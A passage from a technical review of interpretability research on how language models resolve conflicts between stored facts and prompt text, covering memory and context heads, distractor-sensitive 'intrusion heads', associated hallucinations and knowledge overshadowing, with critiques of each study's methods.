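Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. A head that only changes the input to later heads may have an attribution near zero and still determine the answer, so researchers also scale or remove heads to see how the answer changes.

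### Heads for memory and heads for the prompt

Researchers call a disagreement between the prompt and the weights a knowledge conflict. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) created 62,992 such conflicts by pairing each of 248 countries with every other country's capital. Pythia-1.4B gave the prompt's false city 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time. When the researchers multiplied the output of one head in layer 15 by −0.7, the model gave the false city 86.2% of the time and the real capital 4% of the time.

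A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution, so this result shows what the head can do more than what it normally does. The opposite change was much harder to produce, as amplifying the same head raised the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head mostly promoted geographical words, and the adjustment did not have the same effect on CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many subjects. The head therefore probably helps recall geography rather than controlling whether the model relies on memory or the prompt in general.

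Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed larger groups of attention heads from eight models, using only questions that a model answered correctly when the false statement was absent. In the later layers they found "memory heads", which support the stored answer, and "context heads", which support the answer given in the prompt. Removing context heads raised the average share of answers that matched the stored one from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share that matched the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

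These groups carried over to new subjects better than the single head did, though unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, removing the context heads found using capitals raised the share of answers given from memory from 42% to 74% for official languages, but only from 37% to 51% for questions about countries.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found attention heads that suppress a false answer given in the prompt. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and GPT-2 small continued with the false answer 96% of the time. Two heads strongly favoured the true answer. They did this mainly by attending to the false answer and lowering its score, and did little to raise the true answer's score. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in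 Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Rejecting a false answer and recalling the true one are therefore partly separate operations. A model that suppressed "Google" but had not stored "Apple" would name some other company.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on the same two models. They also addressed an ambiguity in the prompts, since a model told to "redefine" the iPhone's developer could reasonably answer "Google". When they replaced "Redefine" with "Fact Check" or "Verify", GPT-2 small gave the true answer 3–4% of the time, down from 5%, so it seems to have been copying the sentence rather than following an instruction.

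Much of the copying depended on repetition. When the researchers followed the false statement with a question instead of the same sentence, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time. Strengthening the two suppressing heads then cut false answers from 2,171 to 175, out of 4,329 prompts. True answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and about 1,400 prompts now led to some other answer. One would expect this if the heads suppress the copied word but do not retrieve the fact.

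The original dataset also made the intervention look more general than it was. More than half the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of those contained the right company's name in the question, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other domains, the false answer still won after the intervention.

In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most important heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Newer models may use more heads for this, but direct logit attribution may also have missed some heads that matter. It could easily miss heads like the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in the same model, because those act before any answer is visible in output format.

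In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found evidence that the same attention head can favor the model's stored knowledge with one prompt and the prompt's text with another. They identified four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal made the prompt's false answer more likely when the prompt contained one false sentence. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, removing two of the four made the false answer less likely.

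The effects of removing several heads were not additive either. With a coherent false passage, the right answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the most harmful head raised this to 12%, and removing the three most harmful raised it to 24%, but removing the ten most harmful raised it to only 14%. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, so a head that was harmful before the removal may be useful after it.

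In the largest replication so far, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the real capital 0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" or the same question about another country, but 95% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A head found with only one of these endings might look like a memory head or have no visible role.

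### Are weakly stored facts easier to displace?

Yu and colleagues found that the more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model kept its real capital when the prompt named a false one. This gives some support to the idea that prompts displace only weakly stored facts, in which case a tempting mistake might be little more than a symptom of poor knowledge. But models were also less likely to adopt a false city that was common in the training text, so the outcome depended on the distractor as well as the fact.

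Fouilhé and colleagues found the effect of a country's frequency in 17 of their 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the study's measure of word frequency may not match the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that, with the question format, these two models gave the real capital 0% and 2% of the time, which leaves almost no variation for frequency to explain.

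Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured the strength of the model's answer more directly. They asked six models, all now old, 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, then supplied a document with the answer altered by varying amounts. The more probability a model had given its own answer beforehand, the less often it switched to the document's answer.

The models were also less likely to adopt implausible claims. GPT-4o initially gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when an altered document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. An attention head that only copied numbers from the document would treat both figures the same way, so stored knowledge must affect how far the model uses the document.

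Wu and colleagues did not change how well a model knew a fact, so the relation between confidence and resistance is a correlation. It also disappears in some settings. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source 97–100% of the time when they were least certain of their stored answer and 94–99% when they were most certain. Because these rates are so close to 100%, certainty had little room to make a difference.

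Even a strong relation would not show that weak knowledge fully explains the errors. Suppose copying heads add 4 logits to a false answer. The model will still give the true answer if the recall heads add 5 logits to it, but not if they add only 3. The copying is the same in both cases, and the strength of the fact only determines which answer the model gives. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the models answered every question correctly until the false statement appeared, so weak knowledge alone can't explain those errors.

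Some apparent displacement is ignorance. Fouilhé and colleagues tested what each model could recall when the prompt contained no false statement. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models named none of the book authors correctly. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, the mistake is both tempting and ignorant, because the model had no retrievable fact for the prompt to displace.

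### When the prompt is right

A model is sometimes right to follow the prompt over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 men's football World Cup final, which may have stored Argentina as the world champions. A prompt that reports Spain's victory should override that memory.

The next table shows how often each model in *ClashEval* gave the document's answer, and it separates good reasons for following a document from bad ones.

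| Model | Only the document was right | Only the model's own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted false answers from documents about twice as often. General deference to the prompt would have raised both rates, so it doesn't explain the difference. A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test with only false documents, and removing context heads pushes a model toward ignoring documents.

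### Irrelevant text with no rival answer

Text can also lower a right answer's score without mentioning an alternative. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of text placed before "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how each kind changes Berlin's logit and includes two examples of irrelevant text.

| Kind of text | Example | Change in Berlin's logit |
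|---|---|---|
| States the answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| States a false answer | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Same relation, different subject | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 |

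The longer sentence about computers lowered Berlin's logit almost as much as the claim about Munich did. The computer sentence was not necessarily as likely to cause an error, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If every token's logit fell by 2.3, Berlin's probability would not change. The claim about Munich also gives the model a plausible city to copy.

Kukreja and colleagues examined five base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to find where the right answer lost support. They measured part of the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described, and it barely changed when they added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. The model still enriched "Germany" with its associations, but it also enriched "Computers", and some attention heads copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position.

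Heads that attend to answers of the right type put only about 1% of their attention on the irrelevant text, compared with 19–27% on a correct answer stated in the prompt. The irrelevant text still harmed the model's answer, which suggests that the harm came through other heads.

### Why the right answer loses support

To find those heads, the researchers scored each one on two things together: how much it attended to the irrelevant text, and how much its contribution to the right answer fell. If $a_h^{(i)}$ is the head's attention to the irrelevant text in example $i$ and $g_i$ is the right answer, the score is

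$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \max\left(0,\ \text{DLA}_h^{\text{clean}}(g_i) - \text{DLA}_h^{\text{irrelevant}}(g_i)\right).$$

The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. These heads contribute less to the right answer partly because the researchers selected them for that. But the score does not show which words in the prompt cause this reduction.

Berlin's score fell because the rest of the prompt, especially the question, contributed less to it. The irrelevant words, such as "Computers", had almost no direct effect. In GPT-2 XL, twenty selected heads together contributed 2.95 less to the right answer when a short irrelevant text came first, and the irrelevant words themselves accounted for only 0.04 of that drop.

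Text in the prompt can displace a fact partly because a head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute. A head might give 60% of its attention to the question and 40% to the marker at the start of the text. If full attention to the question would add 5 to Berlin's logit, the head adds 3. If an irrelevant sentence then takes 25% of the attention, 45% is left for the question and 30% for the marker. The head now adds only 2.25, although nothing in the sentence is evidence against Berlin.

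Real heads fit this account less neatly. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the attention that moved to the irrelevant text came from the starting marker, which contributes little to the answer. The largest loss came from the last position, whose content had probably changed in earlier layers. The total loss was also small, at 0.06 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral, so the clearest evidence for this account comes from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.

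Some of the loss may come from having any extra text. When the researchers compared irrelevant sentences with neutral filler of the same length, the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, short irrelevant text raised the average logit for the right answer.

### Masking the intrusion heads

If intrusion heads cause some of the errors, preventing them from attending to the irrelevant text should reduce those errors. Kukreja and colleagues blocked this attention at the last position, and the softmax redistributed it over the remaining words. In the invented example, the question's share of attention rises from 45% back to 60%, and the head again adds 3 to Berlin's score. Blocking also stops the head from copying anything from the irrelevant text.

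The researchers used factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that were important for using helpful text. They then tested the same heads on four other tasks covering mathematics, general questions and medical research. On average, masking these heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to maths problems lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and masking raised it to 59%.

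Masking the top twenty heads, including some that also read helpful text, recovered only 30%. The 57% average is somewhat uncertain too. It includes a 63% recovery on the medical questions, but that figure was 45% when the researchers compared only conditions in which they had tried every intervention.

This is causal evidence that the selected heads contribute to the interference, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by reducing support for the right answer. On the factual questions, masking the heads made the right answer more probable in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Masking had no clear benefit in Qwen, and it slightly lowered the right answer's probability in Llama when the irrelevant text was long. The gains on other tasks may therefore come partly from removing copied words.

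The researchers also replaced the whole state at the last position with one from a run without the distractor, which recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. They did this at layer 30 in three 32-layer models. The answer is nearly complete by that layer, so this result is weak evidence of where the interference begins.

### Distractors and reasoning models

Distracting text also lowers the scores of models that reason in text before answering. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 benchmarks and tested seven reasoning models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, to 62.5 with unrelated chat histories, and to 48.0 with misleading text written to resemble the question.

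The paper reports drops of up to 80%, but its averages are harmonic means, which give low scores extra weight. The 80% drop is for a small model whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, that model's drop would be about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 29% instead of 38%. With the misleading text, Gemini's score fell from 84 to 33 on questions that required combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

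Lee and colleagues report three patterns that might help explain the errors:

- The models' output became more uncertain, as measured by entropy, when the researchers added more distractors. Because they controlled the amount of distracting text, this is evidence that the text raised uncertainty. It does not show that uncertainty caused the errors.
- The models paid disproportionate attention to distractors, especially when they answered incorrectly. This is a correlation. Attention to the distractor may have caused the errors, or a model that had no good answer may have searched the distracting text for one.
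- With distractors present, accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer. This too is correlational, since harder questions could produce both longer reasoning and more errors.

The intrusion-head results are a reason for caution when interpreting attention. Some heads that attended little to irrelevant text failed to prevent the harm, and masking attention helped in some heads but not in others. A map of how much attention a distractor receives can't distinguish a head that changes the answer from one that attends to the text without doing harm. Kukreja and colleagues' masking experiments could distinguish them, but they used base models that had not been trained to reason at length.

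### Do these cases share one mechanism?

False statements and irrelevant text probably work through partly the same mechanisms. Both act largely through attention and contribute to the same final logits. But a false statement adds support for a particular wrong answer, while irrelevant text can weaken the right answer and promote words that don't answer the question.

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes "entrainment heads", which make a model more likely to repeat any word that has appeared in the prompt. The evidence on whether these are the same as the intrusion heads is mixed. None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 8B is among the 36 published entrainment heads, but this is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because chance alone would produce an average overlap of only 0.7 heads. The difference in depth is more convincing, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the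 last third of the model, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

In each of the five models, three to six of the top 20 intrusion heads were also among the top 20 heads that retrieve a stated answer from helpful text. A head that copies "Berlin" from a true sentence could presumably copy "Munich" from a false one, so irrelevant text and false statements may act partly through the same heads. The masking experiments don't show whether this is the case, because they tested irrelevant and helpful text but not false statements.

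Irrelevant text can also weaken the effect of a false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage of about 100 words on plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. The passage raised the rate of the false answer from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one Ministral model, which gave the stored capital more often. These opposite effects are hard to explain if irrelevant text always acts by suppressing stored facts.

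## Do misleading associations use the same machinery as correct recall?

When an association in the weights leads a model to a wrong answer, the evidence so far suggests that the answer comes largely through the same layers and attention heads that produce correct ones. Those components receive different information, and a different candidate ends up with the most support. However, the main study behind this conclusion sorts errors partly by the property it then compares, and it doesn't check whether the model knew the right answer.

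### How ordinary recall can add up to a wrong answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each attention head's contribution to the logits by the words it came from, and found that several kinds of component contribute to the answer. "Subject heads" attend to the subject and raise the logits of things associated with it, such as Rome and Italy. "Relation heads" attend to the relation and raise the logits of many answers of the right type, such as Italy and Spain, almost regardless of the subject. "Mixed heads" do both, and MLP layers also raise the logits of answers of the right type. Italy gets the highest logit because these contributions add up.

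Subject heads often support answers that don't fit the prompt. For example, one gave significant support to "basketball" when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues did not set out to explain errors, and studied only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. But their account suggests how an error could arise even if every component behaves as usual. The table illustrates this with invented contributions for the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

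| Source of support | Honolulu | Chicago | Lawyer | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to "Barack Obama" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads that attend to "city" | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads that combine "Obama" with "born" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The model answers Chicago because Chicago is both a city and strongly linked to Obama. If the heads in the third row added 2 to Honolulu's score instead of 1, the model would answer correctly. If the model had never stored Obama's birthplace, those heads would add nothing, and the model would still answer Chicago. The same heads produce the answer in all three cases.

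### Two stages at which recall can fail

In the standard account of recall, early layers add associated information to the model's representation of the subject, and later attention heads extract the answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, 2024) asked which of these stages fails when a model is wrong. They tested Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on about 80,000 fill-in prompts about capitals, manufacturers, native languages and similar facts.

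For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP layer at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they called the mistake an extraction error, because the model had apparently retrieved the answer and then failed to select it. Otherwise they called it an enrichment error. Extraction errors made up 78% of Llama-2's errors, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's.

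An "extraction error" does not prove that the model knew the fact. The 1% threshold is lenient, because the right answer needs to pass it in only one layer. If Llama-2's 32 layers ranked words at random and independently, an unrelated word would pass in at least one layer with probability $1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.28$. Real layers are neither random nor independent, so this is only a rough guide, but some extraction errors may involve no real retrieval. Honolulu could also rank highly for Obama just because the two names often appear together, even if the model had not stored it as his birthplace.

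Some of the answers scored as errors may not be errors. Among six examples that Yu and colleagues drew at random, Llama-2 completed "Vladimir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia". The dataset gives Germany as the right answer, but Nabokov was born in St Petersburg, Russia. In another example, the model completed a prompt about where something "is formed in" with "April", which would be reasonable if the prompt were about when it is formed.

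To test what caused the errors, the researchers used a form of activation patching:

1. They ran the prompt normally and measured how strongly the model preferred its wrong answer $o'$ to the right answer $o$, using $y = \log\frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent the subject at the input, and kept only noise that reduced $y$.
3. They exchanged the state of one component at a time between the two runs and measured how much $y$ changed.

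The components with the largest effects were lower MLP layers at the subject's position for enrichment errors and upper attention layers at the last position for extraction errors.

This is causal evidence that the two groups of errors depend on different places in the network, but weaker evidence about what would repair them. The noise the researchers kept reduced $y$ from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, so the wrong answer typically remained about ten times as likely as the right one. Random noise is unlikely to supply a missing fact. More plausibly, it weakened the link between the subject and the wrong answer, and the patching showed where that link had its effect.

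Yu and colleagues also compared the two groups on measures that don't depend on the logit lens. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Measure | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of noise samples that failed to make the model prefer the right answer | 86% | 45% |
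| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Here, the association between two words is the inner product of their input vectors. Extraction errors involve subjects strongly associated with both the right and wrong answers, as Obama is with Honolulu and Chicago. But the wrong answer had the stronger association in both groups of errors, so association may also contribute to the wrong choice when the model has retrieved little about the subject.

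Noise reversed the model's preference much more often for extraction errors than for enrichment errors, as expected if the right answer were a close second. The researchers write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but this contradicts their reported entropy, which is slightly higher for extraction errors and so indicates less certainty there.

Where enrichment happens may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token. A researcher who tests only MLP outputs could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks a fact it retrieves through attention.

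Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to raise the right answer's score in both MLP and attention outputs. After this training, Llama-2 answered 47.6% of reworded Natural Questions correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the training included the right answers and treated both kinds of error alike, so the gain does not confirm that the two kinds have separate causes.

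### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues started from the wrong answer instead of the right one. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. (Obama's birthplace is an illustration and not part of their data.) They sorted the answers in four steps:

1. The model completes the prompt, and the researchers set aside the correct answers.
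2. They run each remaining prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens, so that later positions can't draw on information about the person.
3. They measure how far this shifts the model's probabilities for the next token.
4. If the shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, they label the error an associated hallucination. Otherwise they label it unassociated.

They measure the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average, then

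$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.53. If it changes them from 50% each to 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.007.

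Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655, respectively. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's in this dataset.

The researchers next intervened at each layer in three ways: they corrupted the subject's states, blocked attention from the last position to the subject, and corrupted the states at the last position. The effects were very similar for correct answers and associated errors, with the same components mattering at roughly the same depths. The effects were much weaker throughout for unassociated errors.

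Other comparisons gave the same grouping. The table shows results for Llama.

| Measure | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the subject's states in layers 10–15, relative to correct answers | 1 | about 1 | about 0.95 |
| Share of answers about the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |
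| Similarity between final-position states within each group, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Entropy of the prediction | low | low | high |

A state's size is the length of its vector, and it tends to be greater for names that appear often in training. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so vectors that point the same way score 1. In early layers, the similarity between final-position states is about 0.9 in all three groups because the prompts share the same few templates. Information about a particular person then pushes the states in different directions, but they stay closer together when the model has little such information, as with Brenda Johnston.

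Cheang and colleagues measured how well the groups separate using the Silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Compared with correct answers, the coefficient was 0.397 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors. They conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something from its weights, not whether the result is true.

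Associated errors were concentrated among well-known people, but even for the most popular group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

### How much of the similarity comes from the labels?

The method guarantees part of this result. An error counts as associated only if blocking attention to the subject changes the prediction more than it does for the average correct answer, so blocking the same attention layer by layer will show a strong effect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the other two interventions, on the subject's states and on the final position, as independent checks.

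These checks are not fully independent. Attention carries information from the subject's states, so corrupting those states should affect the prediction whenever that attention does. The final position's states determine the prediction in every case, and corrupting them can shift the prediction more if it was originally concentrated on a few tokens.

The label may therefore partly measure confidence. Suppose that blocking the subject always leaves the model with a broad guess across common first names. Blocking would then greatly change a prediction that gave one unusual name a probability of 90%, but barely change one that was already a broad guess. Associated errors would have low entropy partly because of how they were selected. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare associated and unassociated errors with equal entropy.

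The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers split the errors at the threshold but kept all the correct answers together, even though many of these must depend on the subject less than the average correct answer does. Splitting the correct answers by the same rule would let the researchers test whether the weakly dependent ones resemble unassociated errors. If they do, that would be stronger evidence that dependence on the subject affects the internal states more than truth does.

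Popularity is the best available check because it comes from Wikipedia page views rather than the model. Measuring the size of the subject's states also requires no blocking, though a 5% difference is small. Both support the view that associated errors involve subjects the model has learned a good deal about.

A model's answer can depend on the subject's name even if the model has learned nothing about the person. For example, a Japanese name makes the model more likely to give a Japanese name for the father. This could account for some associated errors, but it probably isn't the main source, since obscure people have informative names too and only 1% of answers about them were associated errors.

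Correct answers and associated errors differ somewhat internally, even though the two groups overlap. A probe on Llama's final-position states distinguished them somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69. A direction in the states can carry some information about correctness even when the groups don't form separate clusters. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found a slightly different pattern across layers when models recalled a wrong fact than when they recalled a right one.

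The largest gap is that Cheang and colleagues never tested whether the models had stored the right answers. Some unassociated errors may therefore be failures to recall a stored answer. In Calderon and colleagues' data, such failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

### Associations that researchers planted

Researchers who plant associations in the training data don't have to define them by blocking attention. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and other attributes, and trained small models on half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers could then raise $\rho$ while keeping everything else the same.

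As $\rho$ rose, methods based on confidence and on internal states became much worse at identifying hallucinations. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. These results don't rely on Cheang and colleagues' labels, and they support the claim by Cheang and colleagues that association makes wrong answers look more like recalled facts.

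The test included people whom the model had never seen, so the model could not have stored the right answers. When it wrongly gave the city that usually went with the surname, the mistake was both tempting and ignorant. It was also a sensible guess, because at $\rho = 0.9$ the usual city is right for slightly more than 90% of people. A model could therefore be about 90% confident and well calibrated overall, but still confidently wrong about the exceptions. The researchers also proved that, within a simplified class of models, those that generalise well become confident about unseen cases wherever the training data contains a strong correlation.

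Wang and colleagues also tested four existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on SimpleQA. They estimated association by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in both the question and the model's answer by the number that mention either. The models' answers were more confident and consistent when this overlap was high. However, Wang and colleagues grouped right and wrong answers together, and right answers probably overlap more with their questions. Some of the rise in confidence may therefore come from a larger share of right answers, so the planted associations are better evidence about cause.

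### Why both accounts can be true

Yu and colleagues conclude that errors have two distinct mechanisms, and Cheang and colleagues conclude that one kind of error shares its mechanism with correct answers. These conclusions are compatible because the two groups asked different questions.

Cheang and colleagues asked which components the model's answer depends on. When the model wrongly gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, these are the components of ordinary recall, which would correctly produce Chicago if the prompt asked where he had worked as a community organiser. Yu and colleagues asked which components, if changed, would shift the model from the wrong answer towards the right one. In this example, these might be the upper attention heads that promoted Chicago over Honolulu. Those heads can be part of normal recall and still be where this recall went wrong.

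Whether a hallucination is associated or unassociated depends on whether the wrong answer relies on the subject, while whether it is an extraction or enrichment error depends on whether the right answer appeared during enrichment. These two properties can combine in four ways, so associated hallucinations shouldn't be equated with extraction errors, or unassociated ones with enrichment errors.

| | Wrong answer depends strongly on the subject | Wrong answer depends weakly on the subject |
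|---|---|---|
| **Right answer appears during enrichment** | Honolulu is available, but Chicago wins | Honolulu is available, but the model gives a generic answer |
| **Right answer does not appear** | Only the link to Chicago is available | Almost nothing is available, and the model gives a plausible city |

Extraction errors were the large majority of errors in Llama-2, while associated errors were a small minority in Llama 3, which suggests that the two labels pick out different errors in practice. This comparison is rough because the models, prompts and thresholds all differed. A better test would apply both labels to the same errors and separately check whether the model had encoded each fact. It would be especially informative to compare associated errors on facts the model had encoded with those on facts it had not. If both groups had the same causal maps, the model would be producing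 tempting answers in the same way whether or not it knew the right one.

### When a common fact overshadows a rare one

Associations can produce errors even when every statement in the training data is true. A model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, because the link between "North Korea" and its leader is so strong that "singer" has too little influence on the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*.

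To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements. Some statements shared most of their words but differed in one part, which determined the right answer. Let $A$ be the common version and $B$ the rare one. The relative rate of overshadowing is

$$R = \frac{p(\text{answer to } A \mid \text{prompt } B)}{p(\text{answer to } A \mid \text{prompt } A)}.$$

If the model gives $A$'s answer to 90% of $A$ prompts and 45% of $B$ prompts, then $R$ is 0.5. Dividing by the success rate on $A$ corrects for how well the model has learned the common statements.

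The researchers varied how much more common $A$ was, from 2:1 to 100:1. They found that $R$ rose with the logarithm of this ratio $P$:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to $R$, although this can't continue indefinitely because $A$'s answer can't appear more than 100% of the time. $R$ also rose with the logarithm of model size, and with that of the prompt's length relative to the part that distinguishes $B$. When the researchers used these curves to predict errors in fine-tuned models, the predictions were off by 8.0% on average.

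An example with GPT-4o suggests that overshadowing can occur without ignorance. When asked in one sentence about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When the word "dead" appeared within a longer description, it answered 50%, the familiar answer to the original thought experiment. The prompt stated that the cat was dead, so the model didn't need to recall an obscure fact. In the North Korean case, by contrast, the model may not know any North Korean singers.

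The researchers also tried to recover overshadowed answers with a method that compares the model's predictions for the full prompt $X$ with its predictions for a prompt $X'$ that lacks the neglected word. For most candidate answers $y$, the new score is

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X').$$

Suppose Kim Jong Un has a probability of 50% with the word "singer" and 60% without it, while a real singer has 5% with it and 1% without it. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.83 for Kim and 5 for the singer, so the singer now ranks first. On the researchers' own test of overshadowing, this method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The original probabilities must have contained useful information about many of the right answers, even though another answer ranked first.

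Zhang and colleagues left the model's internal states for future work. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined them during training, using Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and similar artificial data. Early in training, overshadowing often approached 100%, because the common statements accounted for most of the error that training was reducing. Later, the rare statements made up more of the remaining error, and overshadowing fell to zero. As it fell, some attention heads began to focus on the distinguishing word.

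In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began to overshadow rare facts earlier but also recovered faster. This complicates the claim that larger models overshadow more, because the comparison depends on how far training has progressed. A rare fact may appear only a few times in ordinary training text, so a model might never reach the recovery stage.

It also makes competition harder to distinguish from ignorance. At the peak, a model that always gives the common answer may not have learned the rare one yet. During recovery, there is some evidence that the model has learned it. Huang and colleagues removed connections from a model that still gave the common answer, and the remaining network gave the rare one. But they chose how many connections to remove by maximising the rare answer's advantage, so this is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the repair without using the answer.

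### When unreliable components outvote reliable ones

Competition is easier to study in tasks where every right answer follows from a rule. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models of up to 7 billion parameters could close the brackets in short lines of code. After `print(str(str(str(123`, for instance, the next token should be four closing brackets. All the models succeeded when the code needed one or two closing brackets, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when the code needed four.

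The researchers measured which number of brackets each attention head and MLP neuron promoted. Most components were reliable only in a narrow range of cases, and many promoted right and wrong tokens together. But one attention head in CodeLlama-7B promoted the right token almost 100% of the time across all four versions of the task, while the whole model averaged 96%. In that model, the other components sometimes outweighed this head when it promoted the right token.

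If a model makes mistakes because its reliable components have too little influence, strengthening them should help. Rai and colleagues multiplied the output of the most reliable attention heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Doing this to ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Accuracy on one and two brackets stayed almost perfect, so the change did not just make the model add more brackets.

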